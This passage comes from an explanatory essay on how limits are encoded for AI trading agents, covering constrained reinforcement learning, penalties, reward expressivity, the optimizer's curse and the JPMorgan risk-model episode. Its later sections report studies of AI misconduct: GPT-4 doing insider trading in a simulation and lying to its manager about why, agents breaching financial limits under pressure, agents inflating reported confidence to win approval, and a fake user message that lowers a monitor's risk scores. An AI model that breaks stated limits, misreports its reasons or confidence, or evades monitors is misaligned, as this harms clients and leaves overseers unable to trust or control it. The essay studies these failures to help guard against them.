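where $J_c$ is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget. Profit doesn't enter $J_c$, so a profitable year doesn't pay for extra risk.

### Four limits on the same ten trades

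Suppose an agent makes ten trades. Each time it chooses between a risky trade that pays 10 and uses 1 unit of risk, and a safe trade that pays 2 and uses none. The first three policies in the table all earn 44 on average, and the last earns 20.

| Policy | Average risk used | Chance of using more than 3 units | Average risk used in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risky trade with a 30% chance each time | 3 | 35% | 5.6 |
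| Take it all ten times with a 30% chance, otherwise never | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| Take it the first three times, then stop | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Always take the safe trade | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A CMDP with a budget of 3 and no discounting limits the average risk, so it allows all four policies. A limit on the chance of a breach works like a cap on value at risk. A 32% limit allows the all-or-nothing policy and rejects the one that decides afresh each time. A cap of 6 on conditional value at risk, the average in the worst 10% of runs, does the reverse. A limit can also apply to each trade, and a ban on risky trades allows only the last policy.

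Only the limit on every trade rules out violations entirely, unless the CMDP's budget is zero. In that case the two are equivalent, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are always zero. A firm that wants no violations but sets a small positive average budget still allows some.

Discounting loosens a budget further. With $\gamma=0.9$, a unit of risk on the thirteenth trade counts as 0.28, so a budget of 0.3 rules out that unit of risk on the first trade but allows it on the thirteenth. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this by limiting the undiscounted probability of reaching a forbidden state, and for that reason they treat their problem as distinct from a CMDP.

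### A budget that no fixed penalty reproduces

Now let the agent trade indefinitely with a budget averaging 0.3 units of risk per trade. If it takes the risky trade a fraction $q$ of the time, it earns an average of $10q+2(1-q)=2+8q$ per trade. The best policy within the budget therefore has $q=0.3$ and earns an average of 4.4 per trade.

A designer might replace the budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of risk. The agent then maximises $2+(8-\lambda)q$. At a penalty of 7.99 it takes the risky trade every time, and at 8.01 it never does. At exactly 8 it is indifferent between all values of $q$, so its reward does not favour 0.3.

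The 40% cap on shares in the earlier portfolio example didn't have this problem. Each extra million of shares was worth less than the one before, so a charge of €18,000 stopped the agent exactly at the cap. Here every risky trade is worth 8 more than a safe one, so if the agent gains by making one, it gains by making all of them.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem also arises beyond trades with constant payoffs. In its example, an agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places that it monitors, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. The best policy therefore splits its time equally among the three. If the designer instead rewards the agent for each visit, the agent either neglects the monitored places or stays in one of them permanently,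 except at one exact pair of rewards, where every policy scores the same.

A penalty in the reward function should often fail to reproduce a constraint exactly. A Markov decision process (MDP) without constraints always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, while a constrained MDP (CMDP) often requires the agent to randomise. When only random policies solve the CMDP, any penalty that makes one of them optimal must make some non-random policy optimal too.

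### The right price exists but doesn't give the policy

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. For each penalty $\lambda$, the maximum value of the Lagrangian $2+8q-\lambda(q-0.3)$ is $10-0.7\lambda$ for penalties up to 8 and $2+0.3\lambda$ above 8. This maximum is lowest at $\lambda=8$, where it equals 4.4. The best policy within the budget also earns 4.4, so the duality gap, which is the difference between these two figures, is zero.

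*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets all the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Rewards and costs are weighted sums of these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, some third policy has exactly those shares, so its rewards and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The best reachable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. In the trading example this function is $2+8b$, and its slope of 8 is the shadow price of risk.

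They prove as well that little goes wrong when a neural network represents the policy, provided the network can imitate any policy closely.

A penalty of 8 correctly reflects the worth of the firm's risk budget and gives the right value of 4.4, but it doesn't ensure the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best policy within the budget is always among those that are optimal at the right penalty, but that other policies can be optimal too. In the trading example, every policy is optimal at a penalty of 8, including the one that takes the risk every time, so the penalty doesn't limit the agent's risk at all.

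The theorem also assumes that the designer has one correct model of how states follow actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are known only within a range. The duality gap is positive in this example and returns to zero when the range shrinks to a point. Nobody knows a market's transition probabilities exactly, so a designer who wants a guarantee across a range of models can't assume that the right penalty gives even the right value.

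### Letting the penalty move

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the penalty part of the state, so that the agent learns in advance what to do at every possible penalty. Once the agent is in use, a program adjusts the penalty after each round, as in the earlier portfolio example.

Suppose that in the trading example the program adds the risk used minus 0.3 to the penalty after each trade. The penalty starts at 7.95 and rises to 8.65 when the agent takes the risky trade. Three safe trades bring it down to 7.75. The agent then takes the risky trade followed by two safe ones, and does the same again, which returns the penalty to 7.95. Over these ten trades the agent has taken three risks and earned 44, or 4.4 per trade, without ever following the policy of taking the risk with 30% probability on each trade.

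They prove that this method meets each limit on the long-run average with probability one, and that the average reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible. That distance is proportional to the program's step size and is at most 0.245 per trade in this example. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that meets the limits with room to spare, and unbiased measurements of what the agent has used. In a simulation where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met all four requirements over 200,000 steps.

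The guarantee covers only the average. If the penalty in the trading example starts at zero, the agent takes twelve risky trades in a row before the penalty passes 8. That is harmless if the limit is on the average, but a risk department would be unlikely to accept it for a limit that has to hold every day.

The moving penalty works because it is a record of past overspending. A designer can also put that record in the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and reduces the reward when the total breaks the constraint. It also extends the method to limits on the chance of a breach and on conditional value at risk. Suppose the agent with ten trades may never use more than 3 units of risk in a run. If its state includes the number already used, a penalty of 9 for each unit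 beyond the third is enough to enforce the limit. The agent takes three risky trades and earns 44, and the reward is again an ordinary function of state and action.

### How large a penalty has to be to mean "never"

With a budget of zero, the trading example is easier for the defender of penalties. Any penalty above 8 makes the safe trade the agent's only optimal choice. The strictest limit is therefore the one that a fixed penalty reproduces best, as long as payoffs stay the same. (Slater's condition fails here, because no policy uses less than zero risk, but the duality gap in this example is still zero.)

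Then the market offers a risky trade that pays 30. With a penalty of 20, the agent nets 10 from the risky trade and 2 from the safe one, so it takes the risky trade. The penalty would have to exceed 28 for the agent to prefer the safe trade.

A designer who knows the range of possible payoffs can solve this in advance. Suppose every reward lies between $m$ and $M$, and the agent always has a permitted action. From the moment of a breach onwards, the agent can gain at most

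$$\frac{M-m}{1-\gamma}$$

over an agent that keeps to the rule, even if the breach leads to the highest reward for ever. Any larger penalty makes every breach a bad choice. With rewards between 2 and 30 and $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty above 2,800 is enough, and the agent's best policy is then the most profitable one that never breaks the rule.

A reward function with a finite penalty can therefore express "never" when payoffs are bounded. The difficulty is setting $M$, which requires knowing the most that any forbidden trade could be worth to the agent, including trades that nobody has invented yet. If the estimate is too low, a forbidden trade can be worth making despite the penalty.

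An infinite penalty avoids the need to estimate how large the penalty should be. Sootla and colleagues proposed a method that tracks how much of a safety budget the agent has left and sets its reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes this as a way to satisfy constraints almost surely, meaning with probability one. The paper itself uses a bounded reward, because its proofs about how much reward the agent loses and how far it breaches the constraints while learning depend on bounded values.

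Infinite penalties fail when no policy can rule out a breach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require their drone to avoid the playground only with high probability, because uncertainty in its surroundings could make a guarantee impossible. If touching the playground scored minus infinity and every policy carried some chance of it, every policy would have an expected score of minus infinity, and a tiny chance of contamination would score no better than certain contamination. A fund with a 5% issuer cap has the same problem if a jump in the price of a bond it holds can push it over the cap overnight.

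### Getting the best policy right and the others wrong

A trained agent rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how its reward ranks the policies it might learn instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They prove that a single Markov reward can express a task with several objectives only if the task amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. The result assumes that the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

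With a budget of 0.3, policies in the trading example should get better as $q$ rises from zero to 0.3 and worse after that. Under any fixed penalty, the score is a straight line in $q$, so it cannot rise until 0.3 and then fall. Skalse and Abate's exceptions are cases where the limit does not change how profit ranks the policies, for example because every policy meets the limit or because profit and compliance rank all policies the same way.

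With a zero budget, the failure is less obvious. Suppose the agent can also hold cash, which earns nothing and has no risk, and the firm wants to minimize risk first and maximize profit second. With a penalty of 20, the best policy is still the safe trade, as the firm wants. But a policy that takes the risky trade 1% of the time and the safe one otherwise scores $2.08-0.20=1.88$, while cash scores 0. A learner that has found only these two policies will choose the one that breaches, even though the firm would prefer cash. Raising the penalty to 2,000 doesn't remove the problem, because a policy that breaches once in 2,000 trades still scores about 1.

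Skalse and Abate agree that rewards can express much more if only the best policy matters. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for forbidden ones makes a policy optimal exactly when it never takes a forbidden action. This reward expresses the prohibition but gives the agent no incentive to make a profit.

The same analysis extends to attitudes to risk. An investor may prefer a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2 million or nothing. A designer could try to capture this preference with a reward that makes the agent's total reward a curved function of the money. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward does this over all possible sequences of states and actions, because it can only rescale the original total and add a constant. The Kelly bettor avoids this problem because the logarithm of wealth is already a sum, with one term for each bet.

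*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a small case in which such rewards fail. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, which score $1.5-0.75=0.75$. Choosing the opposite of what it first received always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The better policy depends on the first payment, so an agent whose state doesn't include that payment can't follow it.

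Skalse and Abate's last group of tasks concerns what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. A client might require an agent to be able to sell everything within a day, without wanting it to sell anything. If trading volumes in a market are known, a designer can list the positions that fail this test and penalise them. But no single reward on states and actions works in every market, because the same position can be easy to sell in one and impossible in another. If volumes fall sharply, the list becomes wrong even though the client's instruction hasn't changed.

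### Rules about combinations of actions

A client might tell an agent to buy a share exactly once today, either in the morning or in the afternoon. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot pick out some sets of acceptable policies, and their main example has the same structure as the client's instruction.

Suppose the state is only the time of day. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the rewards for buying and not buying in the morning, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the same for the afternoon, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies score $m_1+n_0$ and $m_0+n_1$. The two unacceptable ones, buying twice and not buying at all, score $m_1+n_1$ and $m_0+n_0$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are.

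The difficulty disappears if the state also records whether the agent has already bought. Many financial limits avoid the difficulty because they depend on facts the state already contains. An issuer cap, for example, concerns the agent's current holding, which any sensible state for a trading agent includes.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random and the environments were toy examples, the results are weak evidence of how often a real mandate would have no suitable reward.

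Their more practical result is an efficient algorithm that takes a finite, fully known environment and a set of acceptable policies, then finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The environment must be known because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them. These results apply to deterministic policies and to rewards that don't depend on history.

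Separate limits can express what a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the share purchase example, suppose each purchase counts as 1 and the total must be at least 1 and at most 1. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both limits. But an agent that flips a coin each time to decide whether to buy also meets them, because it buys once on average, even though it will sometimes buy twice. If the agent may randomise, the limits would also need to use the purchase history.

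### The case for reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver and colleagues made the related claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

A defender could apply the second claim to limits, since regulators, clients and risk managers are part of a trading agent's environment. An agent that loses its account after a breach has a reason to learn the rules. This argument is plausible for detected breaches, but it makes compliance depend on detection, as Becker's model does. Even if the second claim is true of how intelligence arises, it doesn't follow that a designer can write a reward for every prohibition.

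Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions for the reward hypothesis. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The standard conditions for maximising an expected value are:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: its preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative is the same.
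4. Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet all four conditions, each history has a utility $u$, and the designer can set the reward for each step to the increase in utility, $u(\text{history after the step})-u(\text{history before})$. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fifth condition guarantees a reward that depends only on the latest step. Roughly, adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

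Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity, and the trading example violates both. With a budget of 0.3, the agent prefers the safe trade to the risky one, because taking the risky trade for certain exceeds the budget. Independence then requires the agent to prefer the safe trade for certain to a 30% chance of the risky trade with the safe trade otherwise. But the agent prefers the mixture, because it earns 4.4 on average instead of 2.

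Continuity fails when the budget is zero. The safe trade is better than cash, and cash is better than any risk of a breach. No mixture of the safe and risky trades is exactly as good as cash, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of the risky trade makes the mixture worse than cash. The continuity condition is close to a formal version of the price view, since it requires that some gain can outweigh any breach that is unlikely enough.

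Someone who accepts continuity as a condition of rationality can say that this preference is unreasonable. If the agent's data feed might be wrong, any purchase could turn out to be forbidden, so an agent that refused every chance of a breach would never buy anything. This is a good objection to "never" as a preference about outcomes, but a much weaker one to a rule about which actions an agent may choose on the information it has.

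### Where the designer puts the limit

An MDP lists the actions available in each state, so a designer can prohibit the risky trade by removing it from the list instead of encoding the prohibition in the agent's preferences. The agent then maximises ordinary expected reward over the remaining actions, satisfies all the conditions on its preferences, and earns 2 per trade whether the forbidden trade would have paid 10 or 3,000. The remaining actions are the admissible set of the boundary view, and none of the results about rewards are evidence against restricting actions this way.

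Mathematicians have settled what each design can do under its assumptions. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different choices on two questions that remain open: whether a task is a best policy or a full ranking, and what the state should include. If the state includes history and the task is only a best policy, a reward can express many limits that Skalse and Abate's theorems exclude. Makarova and Abbas cite such limitations of rewards to support leaving the agent's mission in the reward and writing the norm as a separate logical constraint.

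The choice also affects the upkeep needed when the market changes. Someone must check that a penalty still exceeds the largest possible gain from a breach, while a list of actions requires someone to recognise each new forbidden trade before the agent can make it. A risk budget of 0.3 needs further work under either design, because no single risky trade breaks it. The agent's state must include a running count of the risk used before the designer can penalise or remove the trade that would exceed the budget.

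## Whether a confident forecast of profit justifies crossing a limit

A designer who removes a forbidden trade from an agent's list of actions also gives up whatever the trade would have earned. Suppose an agent manages €100 million, may hold at most 5% of it in any one issuer, and already holds €5 million of a company's bonds. It estimates that the bonds are underpriced and forecasts that buying another €5 million would gain €150,000, before allowing for default. The cap exists to limit the loss if the company defaults, and the agent estimates the expected cost of the extra default risk at €40,000. If both figures are right, obeying the cap costs the client €110,000 on average, or €11 million a year if a hundred such cases arise.

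This argument for crossing a limit assumes that the agent is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and that it has counted everything the limit protects. Even if both assumptions hold, someone who treats limits as terms of the authority the client delegated will see the €110,000 only as a reason to ask the client for a higher cap. A client who can't check the forecast may still do better to refuse.

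But the assumptions are also doubtful. The argument holds only if the €150,000 estimate is right for this particular trade, and the agent picked this trade because its estimate was high.

### The best-looking trade is usually overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be too high.

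Suppose an agent tests 20 trading strategies that all have a true edge of zero, and each test has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking strategy should show an edge of about 9.3 points, and a larger one if the agent tests more strategies.

| Strategies tested, all worthless | Expected edge of the best-looking one |
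|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |

The row for three strategies matches Smith and Winkler's example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes. In that example, the expected disappointment with three worthless options is 0.85 standard deviations.

Disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original article suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three options lie one standard error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard errors, rather than the 0.22 first reported. With a gap of two standard errors, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the overestimate is 0.21.

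The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is normal for options of that kind. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a parallel article published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. If the true edges of an agent's strategies average zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and its tests have a standard error of $s$, then

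$$\text{expected true edge} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\times\text{estimated edge}.$$

With $s=5$ and $\tau=5$, half of the estimate is real, so a strategy with an estimate of 9.3 points should earn about 4.7. With $\tau=2$, only 14% is real, and the same strategy should earn about 1.3.

A defender of crossing can rightly reply that an agent which shrinks its estimates correctly isn't subject to the curse, but shrinking them correctly depends on having the right value for $\tau$. If the agent believes $\tau$ is 5 and it is really 1, the agent expects 4.7 points from its best strategy and gets less than 0.4. On a strategy with an estimated edge of 1 point, the same mistake overstates the edge by less than half a point. An agent's record could therefore look fine as long as most of its trades have modest estimates.

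Limits tend to bind on the trades with the highest estimates, because an agent that balances return against risk takes a larger position when it expects a larger return. The agent whose forecast rose from 8% to 12%, for example, raised its position in shares from 62.5% to 100%. If $\tau=2$ and the agent takes its estimates at face value, it overrates a trade estimated at 2 points by 1.7 points and one estimated at 10 points by 8.6. The trades that would exceed a limit by the most are thus likely to be the most overrated.

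Such a trade can still be worth making. If half of the €150,000 in the bond example is real, the trade gains €75,000 for a risk that costs €40,000. If only 14% is real, the gain is about €21,000 and the client is better off with the cap. The decision depends on what share of the €150,000 is real, which the agent can't learn from the bond.

### What limits cost a skilled investor

Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, provide a way to measure how much limits cost an investor with real skill. Their formula is

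$$IR = TC \times IC \times \sqrt{N}.$$

$IR$, the information ratio, is the expected return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that extra return. $IC$, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and actual outcomes, and $N$ is the number of independent forecasts a year. $TC$, the transfer coefficient, is the correlation between the forecasts and the positions the investor holds, both adjusted for risk. Without limits, $TC$ is close to 1.

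An investor with an information coefficient of 0.05 and 400 forecasts has an information ratio of 1 if the transfer coefficient ($TC$) is 1. If the extra return has a volatility of 5%, the investor should beat the benchmark by 5% a year. If $TC$ is 0.6, this falls to 3%.

A benchmark of four equally risky, independent shares, each weighted 25%, can show where a transfer coefficient comes from. An agent expects the shares' returns to differ from the benchmark's by +3, +1, −1 and −3 percentage points.

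| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Share 4 | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | |
| Holding without limits | 100% | 50% | 0% | −50% | 1 |
| Holding without short sales | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Same rule, agent wants bets twice as large | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |

The ban on short sales stops the agent from acting on its forecast that share 4 will do worse than share 3. The bolder agent loses more from the ban because it puts everything into share 1 and can't act on any difference between the other three.

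The expected return lost to limits also grows with the agent's skill. An agent with an information coefficient of zero loses nothing, because the formula gives it an expected return of zero even without limits. An agent that overestimates its information coefficient, perhaps because it chose its strategies by their test results, overestimates the loss by the same proportion.

A limit can improve results even when it rules out the truly best position. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) explain why in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, which studies investors who estimate the risks of many shares and look for the least risky combination. Suppose, for example, that share A has a volatility of 20%, share B has a volatility of 25%, and their correlation is 0.9. The least risky portfolio puts 140% of the money in A and sells B short for 40%, so a ban on short sales is the wrong constraint for an investor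 who knows these figures.

An agent has to estimate them. Suppose it gets A right but puts B's volatility at 30% and its correlation with A at 0.95.

| Portfolio | In A | In B | Volatility the agent expects | True volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with the true figures | 140% | −40% | | 19.5% |
| Best with the agent's estimates | 206% | −106% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| No short sales | 100% | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

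The agent estimates that its own portfolio is much safer than the other two, but it is the riskiest of the three. As with the 20 strategies, the agent searched for the best-looking result and found one that looks good largely because of the agent's errors.

Jagannathan and Ma prove that banning short sales has the same effect as allowing them but lowering the agent's estimates of how strongly the shares it wants to short move with the rest. In this example, the ban is equivalent to the agent estimating B's volatility at 23.7% and its correlation at 0.85. This volatility is closer to the true 25% than the agent's original 30%, but the correlation is about as far below the true 0.9 as the agent's original estimate was above it. They also found that with the ban in place, a simple estimate of risk from past returns did as well as more elaborate statistical methods.

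The ban doesn't help an agent whose estimates are good. With the true figures, shorting B with any amount up to 80% of the money is less risky than not shorting it. The ban helps here only because the agent wanted to short more than twice the right amount. Limits also cause losses when they stop an agent from hedging, or when a rise in volatility pushes many funds over their risk caps at once, forcing them all to sell into a falling market.

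An agent can't conclude that its limit is too tight just because the limit blocks the trade it rates highest. This would happen both to a skilled agent and to one with noisy estimates. To tell the two apart, the firm can record the trades the limit blocked and check later what they would have earned.

### How sure the agent is and how much it can lose

A ceiling on the size of an agent's actions limits how much damage one error can do. A firm would lose that protection if it replaced the ceiling with a confidence threshold, such as letting the agent act freely whenever it is at least 99% sure, because the threshold only controls how often the agent is wrong.

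Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a year and can lose the full amount of any order it gets wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, it makes about ten errors a year. With a ceiling of €100,000 an order, ten errors cost at most €1 million. Without a ceiling, one error might be an order for €20 million. Raising the agent's accuracy to 99.9% reduces the errors to about one a year, but that one could still be the €20 million order. A ceiling alone isn't enough either, since an agent that is wrong half the time could lose €50 million through 500 errors of €100,000 each.

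*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulates another problem that a hard limit misses. Its trading policy reduces positions when trading is expensive and has a hard limit on position size. After period 300 of 500, the policy becomes six times as sensitive to costs, as if it had learned an unapproved habit. It never exceeds the limit, and its profits needn't get worse. A monitor that reran the policy's decisions with different costs detected the change after 7 periods, while one that used only the actual costs and trades took 55. The data are synthetic and the change is large, but the simulation shows how an agent can move far from the policy its firm tested without breaching its limit.

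Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a kill-switch that halts a language-model agent when its "inner" confidence is low. The firm measures this confidence inside the model before the model generates its answer, because generating text biases its stated confidence. In trading, the switch stops the agent from taking new positions. In fraud detection, where wrongly declining a payment also does harm, it sends the decision to a person.

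*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) makes this a general rule for high-risk agents. Low confidence may reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but high confidence is never grounds for skipping an independent check. As in Lavi's Right-to-Act protocol, one failed or missing check blocks the action. A trading agent might send an order for review because its confidence is only 60%, but even at 99.9% it couldn't place the order if the check on the issuer cap were missing.

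Zabolotnii compares this rule, which requires every check to pass, with one that adds up weighted risk signals and allows an action if the total is below a threshold. His test uses coding agents, not trading agents, with 87 constructed violations and 87 harmless cases. Of the violations, 63 should be blocked and 24 sent for human review. With example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 and all 24. The first rule allowed none of the violations, but only after he fixed seven gaps in its checks that the same test had exposed.

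The scoring rule did just as well once he lowered its threshold to the smallest weight or below. He proves that for yes-or-no signals the two rules agree if and only if the threshold is this low, provided each signal is the only one raised in some case. Any one signal is then enough to block the action, the exception that Lavi's proof about weighted scores left open.

Neither rule can stop violations that its checks miss. An AI model from another company wrote 79 new violations without seeing the checks, and both rules allowed the same 35 of them. Some of the 35 were outside what the checks were meant to cover, but even without those and two artefacts of the test setup, 16 of 62 got through. A trading firm with a strict rule against insider trading would have the same problem if its program couldn't recognise inside information.

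Zabolotnii also cites a deployment in which a language model scored each action for risk and held anything at 3 out of 10 or higher for a person to review. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold. The message made the action look safer to the model without giving the agent any authority.

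### Agents that gain from sounding sure

If a firm lets a confident agent exceed its limits, the agent has a reason to report more confidence than its evidence supports. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when this pays. In their model, an agent knows that its action has a probability $p$ of succeeding and reports a confidence $r$. The firm approves the action if $r$ reaches a threshold $r_{\min}$. The agent's payoff is

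$$-w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,R \quad\text{if approved, and}\quad -w_C\,(r-p)^2 \quad\text{if not.}$$

The term $(r-p)^2$ penalises inaccurate reports, $R$ is the reward for the action, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much the agent gains from accuracy and from acting. Without the reward for acting, the best report is always $r=p$. With it, an agent whose true probability is below the threshold does better by reporting $r_{\min}$ whenever

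$$w_A R > w_C\,(r_{\min}-p)^2.$$

Suppose the threshold is 95% and $w_C=1$. If approval is worth 0.03 to the agent, it should report 95% for every trade with a true probability above about 78%. If approval is worth 0.25, it should do so for every trade above 45%. The agent exaggerates most when approval is most valuable. This weakens the argument for crossing, because the trades with the largest forecast profits are the ones whose reported confidence deserves the least trust.

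The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. Lovén and colleagues treat the payoff as what training rewards, and show that for a broad class of policies, training pushes the agent's reports away from the truth. They tested this prediction on language models in 540 configurations, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers each time. All five hypotheses held, and they repeated the result with two more families of models.

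Their main theorem is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, report its true confidence and act without human approval if some of the most useful actions have a true probability below the threshold. An agent can do any two of these, but giving up usefulness works only if a safer action is always available. An agent that asks permission when unsure gives up some autonomy, one that exaggerates its confidence gives up accuracy, and one that sticks to safe actions gives up usefulness.

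Checking the agent's average accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because the firm needs to know how likely each trade is to succeed. Suppose half of the agent's trades have a 99% chance of success and half have an 81% chance. If it reports 90% for all of them, its forecasts are accurate on average, since 90% of the trades succeed overall. But a firm with a 90% threshold would approve every trade, including those with an 81% chance of success.

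A firm can detect ordinary exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes, but halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of outcomes the firm needs. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 20 percentage points with an error rate of 5%, and about 2,400 are enough for 5 points. A trading agent that makes a few large trades a month might never produce that many.

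One of the two proposed remedies is to separate roles. A trading firm could reward one model only for the accuracy of its forecasts and have another decide what to trade. A simpler step is to keep the limit in force however confident the agent is. The agent can still report its confidence to whoever may grant an exception, but that person shouldn't rely on the agent's word alone.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

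In 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

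The office had a limit of $95 million on its value at risk, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. In January 2012, the growing portfolio pushed both figures over their limits. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that one of its own staff had developed. For the same positions on 27 January, the old model gave a figure of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million, which ended the breach.

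The bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force* (2013) found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying in data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank stopped using the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

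The new model hid only one of the warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories from January through April. When another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a risk manager in the office dismissed it as garbage.

The staff who wanted the new model argued that the old one overstated the risk, which can be a good reason to change a model. But if the new model halves every figure, a $95 million limit allows positions that would have measured $190 million under the old one. If the office had kept the old model and asked to double its limit, the approver would have had to decide whether the bank wanted to take twice the risk. In Zabolotnii's design, an agent can't change the bounds on its own authority, and any approval lapses when the rule behind it changes. A firm that applied this to its risk models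 would have to approve the limit again whenever it replaced the model used to measure risk.

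## Whether AI agents keep to stated limits when profit pulls the other way

People sometimes exceed their limits when they are under pressure to make money, as traders at Société Générale and JPMorgan did. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn showed that a language model can do the same. They had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that was doing badly. They told it that management disapproved of insider trading, and then a simulated colleague tipped it off about a merger that wasn't yet public. Although nobody had asked it to break the rule, GPT-4 often bought the shares, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

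That experiment tested one old model in one situation. Later tests have used dozens of models and many kinds of rule, and their results vary widely with the model, the rule and how the pressure reaches the agent.

### Asking for a breach and setting a target

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight language models on Econ-SafeBench, their collection of 828 economic decisions. The agent manages a portfolio, quotes prices as a market maker, advises clients and prices loans, sets wages or runs an online platform. It acts by sending a program commands such as "set this employee's wage to 2,320 yuan". For most rules, a second program compares the number in the command with the limit.

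The researchers wrote several versions of each kind of decision. In some, the agent has only a performance target. In others, the user asks for the forbidden action, or makes a legitimate request while another character, such as a manager or client, pushes the agent to break the limit.

The violation rate in this study is the share of the agent's actions that break the rule, excluding cases where it took no action. It ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a firm's own computers. GPT-5.4's rate was 10.7%, and most of the others were between 24% and 29%.

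Violation rates differ greatly between rules, which the averages don't show. The table gives the rates for a cap on how much of a fund may be in one high-risk asset and for a minimum wage of 2,320 yuan a month.

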